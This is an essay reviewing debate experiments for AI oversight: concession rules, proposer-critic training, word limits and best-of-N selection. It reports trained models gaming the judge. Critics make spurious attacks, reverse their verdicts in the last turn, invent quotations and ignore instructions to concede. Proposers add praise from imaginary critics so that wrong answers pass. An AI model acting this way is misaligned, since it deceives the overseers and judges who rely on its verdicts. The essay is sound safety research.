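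Allowing draws also gives a losing debater a new goal. Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater might cause delay and confusion to force a draw. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and an undecided debate 0. A dishonest debater with a 20% chance of winning can expect −0.6 if the judge decides, so it does better by making the debate impossible to follow and scoring 0. Counting an undecided debate as a loss for both sides would remove that gain, but an honest debater would then lose whenever its opponent caused enough confusion to prevent a decision.

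### Would a dishonest debater concede?

In the studies where concession worked, the models had no incentive to defend a wrong answer. Their wrong answers were mistakes, which a good argument could correct. A debater rewarded for winning with a wrong answer can recognise a good argument against it and still not concede.

If only the honest debater is willing to change its mind, the rule can put it at a disadvantage. Of the models Jiang and colleagues tested, Kimi K2 Thinking gave up correct answers least often, but it still did so on 27% of turns. If that rate held for five turns against an opponent that never gives way, the model would have about a 79% chance of abandoning the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues measured the rate against sincere opponents, so it could be higher or lower against a deliberate liar. But the risk grows with every turn, because the discussion ends as soon as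 the honest model gives in.

A reward for conceding might lead some dishonest debaters to give up. In a reply to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Ethan Elasky wrote that conceding makes little sense in a proposer-critic debate unless it is rewarded. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a concession −0.5. A debater should concede once its chance of winning falls below 25%, because continuing would then score lower on average. A dishonest debater that was very likely to lose would therefore concede without the judge having to find the lie.

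This depends on the dishonest debater correctly predicting that it will lose. Debaters as overconfident as those in Prasad and Nguyen's study would seldom concede for this reward. A dishonest debater also has good reason to continue if the judge is easily misled, so the reward would be least effective when the judge most needs help.

Conceding single points looks more useful against a dishonest opponent, because it does not need the opponent's cooperation. An honest debater can accept the true parts of a misleading argument and attack the step that fails, as in the iceberg debate. The support for this comes only from examples, since Barnes and colleagues never compared debates with and without the option to concede.

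Jiang and colleagues suggest testing a version of their method with assigned positions. One model would defend a wrong answer for a reward while the other, honest model remained free to switch. Researchers could then count how often the honest model abandoned the correct answer.

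## How debaters trained to win behave under these rules

An untrained model follows a debate rule mainly because its instructions contain the rule. Training reinforces whatever wins, including tactics that the instructions forbid. Suppose an untrained critic bluffs in 1% of its turns, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a bluff by 1.5. After twelve rounds, it bluffs in 57% of its turns. Researchers who tested the rule on the untrained model would rarely have seen a bluff.

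Trained debaters keep following a rule only if breaking it lowers their reward. A warning in the prompt about contradictions doesn't ensure this, because debaters lose no reward for a contradiction the judge overlooks. Rules backed by a proof can also fail, as when the models that Guan and Hou trained on prover-estimator debate settled into degenerate strategies. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters under cross-examination or with a penalty for contradictions. The existing experiments use simpler rules, but they show which tactics stricter rules would have to prevent.

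*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported an early success. Training debaters to win increased the judge's correct verdicts, in debates where small Llama 3 models argued assigned sides over two simultaneous turns. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such gain. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its answer. A debater rewarded instead with the logarithm of that confidence, the score used on Michael and colleagues' leaderboard, won only 41% of its debates against one trained on the confidence itself. This win rate measures the two debaters' relative persuasiveness, not the judge's accuracy.

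In each of these debates, one side had to defend a wrong answer, so the experiment can't show whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

### Better solutions and worse verdicts

Newer experiments let the model choose, using debates between a proposer and a critic. After training, developers keep only the proposer's first answer. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer's solutions improve.

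A proposer's solutions can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse. Training often compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average, so the judge only has to favour correct solutions over wrong ones for the proposer to improve. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. A correct solution then scores 0.2 higher on average, and the proposer learns to produce more of them. But if 90% of the solutions are correct, 64% of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

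### Critics that attack every solution

A team at MATS, an AI safety research training programme, saw this split in results it released in July 2026. The team trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems, with a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. In the two-turn version, the critic responded once to the proposer's solution. The four-turn version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

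The proposer's solutions became more accurate in every version. With the weak judge, both kinds of debate produced better solutions than consultancy did, but worse ones than training on the true answers. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, all the versions did about equally well, because that judge could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

In the four-turn debates, the weak judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected correct solutions increasingly often. The same happened to the stronger judge, but more slowly.

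The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, such as by repeatedly insisting that it fell short of a complete proof. The team calls these spurious critiques. A penalty for contradictions would not stop them, because the critic keeps to one position. Cross-examination might work better, because the proposer could ask a frozen copy of the critic which step is wrong, then show the judge either a step the judge can check or the critic's refusal to name one.

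These results come from a single random seed, and the team had refined its debate prompts more than its consultancy prompts. They give stronger support to the claim that a critic can learn such tactics than to the claim that debate trains better proposers.

### Agreeing first and objecting last

In the four-turn version, the critic also learned to begin by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. The critic then declared the solution wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

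The critic has given two opposite verdicts on one solution. A commitment rule would forbid this if it bound the critic to its first verdict. Elasky and colleagues imposed such a rule on untrained critics. A contradiction penalty would also apply, and the judge would need no expertise to impose it, because the two verdicts are opposites.

Either rule might change the tactic without stopping it. A critic that isn't allowed to reverse itself can open with a vague remark that commits it to nothing, then attack in the last turn. To prevent this, the judge would also have to ignore any objection the critic could have raised earlier. A binding first verdict would also stop a sincere critic from reporting a real error if it noticed the error only on a second reading. Letting the critic change its mind, but giving the proposer a reply when it does, would avoid that problem.

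The MATS team suggested two other remedies:

- **A penalty for spurious critiques.** The critic would lose a large amount of reward if the proposer could show that its critique was spurious.
- **Simultaneous final statements.** The critic would no longer see the proposer's last statement before writing its own.

No published work appears to have tested either. The penalty applies only when the judge recognises a critique as spurious, and this is the same judge the critic is already fooling. Suppose the critic earns 1 when the judge rejects a solution and 0 otherwise. If a spurious critique of a correct solution succeeds 60% of the time and the judge recognises it as spurious 20% of the time, the penalty must exceed 3 to make the critique unprofitable. But a penalty of 4 could also deter a critic from pointing out a real error. If the objection would succeed 70% of the time and the judge would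 mistake it for a spurious one 20% of the time, raising it would score −0.1 on average.

If debaters made their statements simultaneously, the critic couldn't adapt to the proposer's last one, but the proposer still couldn't answer a new objection. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a response to an earlier presentation of the MATS work, cites American policy debate, where the team defending the proposal speaks last. In a reply, Ethan Elasky suggested adapting Barnes and Christiano's small payments so that a proposer could buy another round to answer a late objection.

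### Training with short critiques

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training in which the verdicts remained much more reliable. They trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 66% of the problems on its own. It gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the proposer's reward was the share of these verdicts in its favour. The critic received the rest.

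| Source of reward | Peak accuracy of solutions | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Fell | Became steadily less reliable |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Held | Stayed stable for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off | – |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues regard the stability after the peak as more important. Without true answers to check against, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

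They measured the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes both kinds of error into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects. TN and FP are the numbers of wrong solutions that it rejects and accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of those and 15 of the wrong ones is right 80% of the time and has an MCC of 0.40. If it learns to accept nearly everything, say 74 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones, it is still right 75% of the time, but its MCC drops to 0.08.

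Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge. It added remarks to its solutions from an imaginary judge or critic who approved of the work. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one example, nine letters arrive in order on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9 or may receive it later. The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes next. Its solution included comments from an imaginary critic who found no flaws, followed by "Easy win," and the judge accepted it.

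With a critic in the game, the proposer stopped impersonating the other participants, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Quibbling sometimes won it a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

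### What the word limits cost

These results depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, not counting its private reasoning, and penalizing it more the further it went over. In the preliminary runs without limits, long critiques won almost every debate and the accuracy of the solutions collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict it.

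The limits didn't make the critic honest. It still wrote in bold type and capitals and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. With a 150-word limit, it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the accuracy of the solutions stayed about the same.

A short length limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. In one case, a critic showed in fewer than 100 words that the proposer had calculated a minimum at a value that could never occur, but an error spread over several steps might take many more words to explain. Cross-examination would fit such a limit better than extra written argument, because it can give the judge one short answer after a long private exchange.

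The length of the critics' turns may help explain why the MATS team saw verdicts worsen when Kenton and colleagues did not. The MATS team's critics could write up to 768 tokens, or more than 500 words, per turn. Kenton and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suspect that the MATS team cut its models' reasoning short to handicap them, since the problems were easy for the models from the start. Neither group has tested either explanation.

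Kenton and colleagues also tried requiring the proposer to write numbered steps of limited length, with no critic. The format resembles the numbered claims in Barnes and colleagues' rules. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training without a critic and then fell faster, even though numbered steps should make a solution easier to check. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The test is weak evidence about numbered claims in a debate, where an opponent can use the numbers to attack.

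Another possible defence is using several different judges. Eight verdicts from one model reduce random error, but a tactic that exploits the model's weaknesses can win all eight. Carro and colleagues call judge exploitation an open challenge for debate training. They tested groups of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% afterwards, but no method of combining verdicts significantly helped model judges. The debaters had no training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixed panel would be harder to exploit.

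### An instruction to concede

Kenton and colleagues gave their critics one of two prompts. Under the "Honest Broker" prompt, the critic's first duty was to the truth. It had to identify an error that changed the answer or, if the solution was correct, confirm it. Under the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, the critic had to present the strongest evidence against the solution. If it found no error, it was not to call the solution correct, and had to point the judge to the part that most deserved attention.

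After training, critics behaved the same way under both prompts. Early on they often conceded, but by the end they rarely did, even when their instructions required it. The reward discouraged conceding. A critic that confirms a correct solution will probably receive nothing, while one that wins one of the eight votes with a quibble receives 0.125, so any objection with some chance of success has a higher expected reward than agreement.

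The prompts may still have affected the solutions, but Kenton and colleagues didn't publish a separate accuracy for each. Their figure of 74.7% pools four training runs, three with different word limits and one with the second prompt. They did show that debaters stop following an instruction to concede if conceding lowers the reward.

The same pressure can override an instruction to be dishonest. Kenton and colleagues instructed some proposers to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. During training, these proposers learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. They reached about the same peak accuracy as the others, presumably because correct solutions were easier to defend. However, a critic instructed to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors. The judge kept accepting them and its verdicts got worse, although the proposer's solutions still improved.

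Rewarding critics for telling the truth might not be enough either. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward a critic whenever it led the judge to the right verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions instead, it learned to do that reasonably well. The critic could therefore tell which solutions were correct and still struggle to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too erratic to learn from. They also tried debates that allowed draws, which did no better than training without a critic.

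In the main experiments, one model played both roles, so the model that developers keep for its solutions has also practised bluffing as a critic. A commenter on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* worried that training a model to argue aggressively could encourage bad behaviour elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the solutions and the verdicts, so their results can't show whether this happens.

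### Giving the proposer a reply

Kenton and colleagues also tested debates in which the proposer answers the critique and has the last word. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, this reply showed no advantage. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. This judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when the proposer could reply and were least reliable with no critic. Solution accuracy followed the same order. With the weakened judge and a reply, the proposer was almost as accurate as with the normal judge and no reply.

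This is the closest available test of giving the proposer the last word. The reply also adds text and another chance to correct the critic, so the test does not isolate the effect of speaking order.

In one debate, the critic found nothing wrong with a correct solution but still told the judge to look closely at a derivative. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained its purpose, and the judge ruled correctly. Replies caused new problems in other debates, where proposers learned to write in capitals and accuse the critic of misconduct. When there was no reply, critics facing the weakened judge often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question.

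The numbered claims used by Barnes and colleagues, or the automatic marking of genuine quotations used by Michael and colleagues, could stop the invented quotations without the judge's help. Neither method would catch a false claim about what the question means.

Kenton and colleagues also looked for the endless cycling that Barnes and colleagues feared in their cross-examination game. They matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in training and found no clear cycles. But that fear came from requiring frozen copies to agree with each other, and Kenton and colleagues' game has no such copies.

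### Selecting arguments instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so in July 2026 researchers at Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper method, best-of-N selection, to study what the pressure to win leads to. This method leaves the model unchanged. The model generates many solutions and critiques, a judge scores them, and the selection favours the ones that win.

For each problem, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. With replies, that takes more than 50,000 responses and costs about $500 per problem. They then calculated what would happen if a debater drew n responses at random, with repeats allowed, and used the one the judge liked best. If the responses are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of using the one ranked r is:

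P(r) = (r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the proposer uses the judge's favourite 18% of the time and one from the bottom half only 0.1% of the time. Increasing the number of draws, n, puts more pressure on the proposer to win. The critic chooses the same way, but favours critiques that lower the judge's opinion of the solution.

The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered with a single word. The 28 problems covered programming, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. When the researchers selected programming solutions by the judge's opinion alone, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered the solutions' accuracy. On the puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

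Adding a critic generally improved the selected solutions, and on programming and Lean it reduced the harm from selecting the solutions the judge preferred. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean. On programming and puzzles, debate also beat giving the proposer an equivalent amount of extra reasoning, so longer transcripts alone did not explain the gains. On Lean, extra reasoning worked better than debate.

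These figures describe the solutions, and the study did not count wrong verdicts. It therefore shows that more rounds can protect the selection of good answers, but not whether the judge decided more cases correctly. It also couldn't reproduce the critic that agrees and then reverses, because the prompts forbade either side from conceding.

One programming example shows how a critic can win with a false statement. The problem is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a tree. For a tree with two branches of one point each, the proposer's formula gives 6, but the true answer is 5. In one critique, the critic tried this case, miscalculated the answer as 6 and reported that the formula matched. The judge then gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In another critique, the critic correctly said that the formula fails but gave the true answer as 4, and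 the judge's estimate fell to zero. Under a rule that any exposed falsehood loses the debate, the proposer could have pointed out this mistake and won with a wrong solution.

### Whether the critic needs training

Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference to the accuracy of the solutions. According to a follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment study, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques of a solution helped a great deal. Picking the most damaging critique added little beyond that, except in programming debates with replies. If this holds more widely, much of the benefit comes from collecting several opinions, and a critic would not need a reward for winning, which taught the MATS team's critic to attack correct solutions.

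Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, using critics that did not learn alongside the proposer worked no better than using no critic, and sometimes worse.

The disagreement may come from differences in how much pressure the proposer was under. Best-of-N selection can only choose among outputs the model already produces, while a long training run can teach a proposer new ways to get past a critic that never changes. This is how the imaginary judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiment spread to nearly every solution. The Arcadia Alignment researchers had too few samples to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic, and they suggest a benefit might appear on harder problems or under heavier selection.
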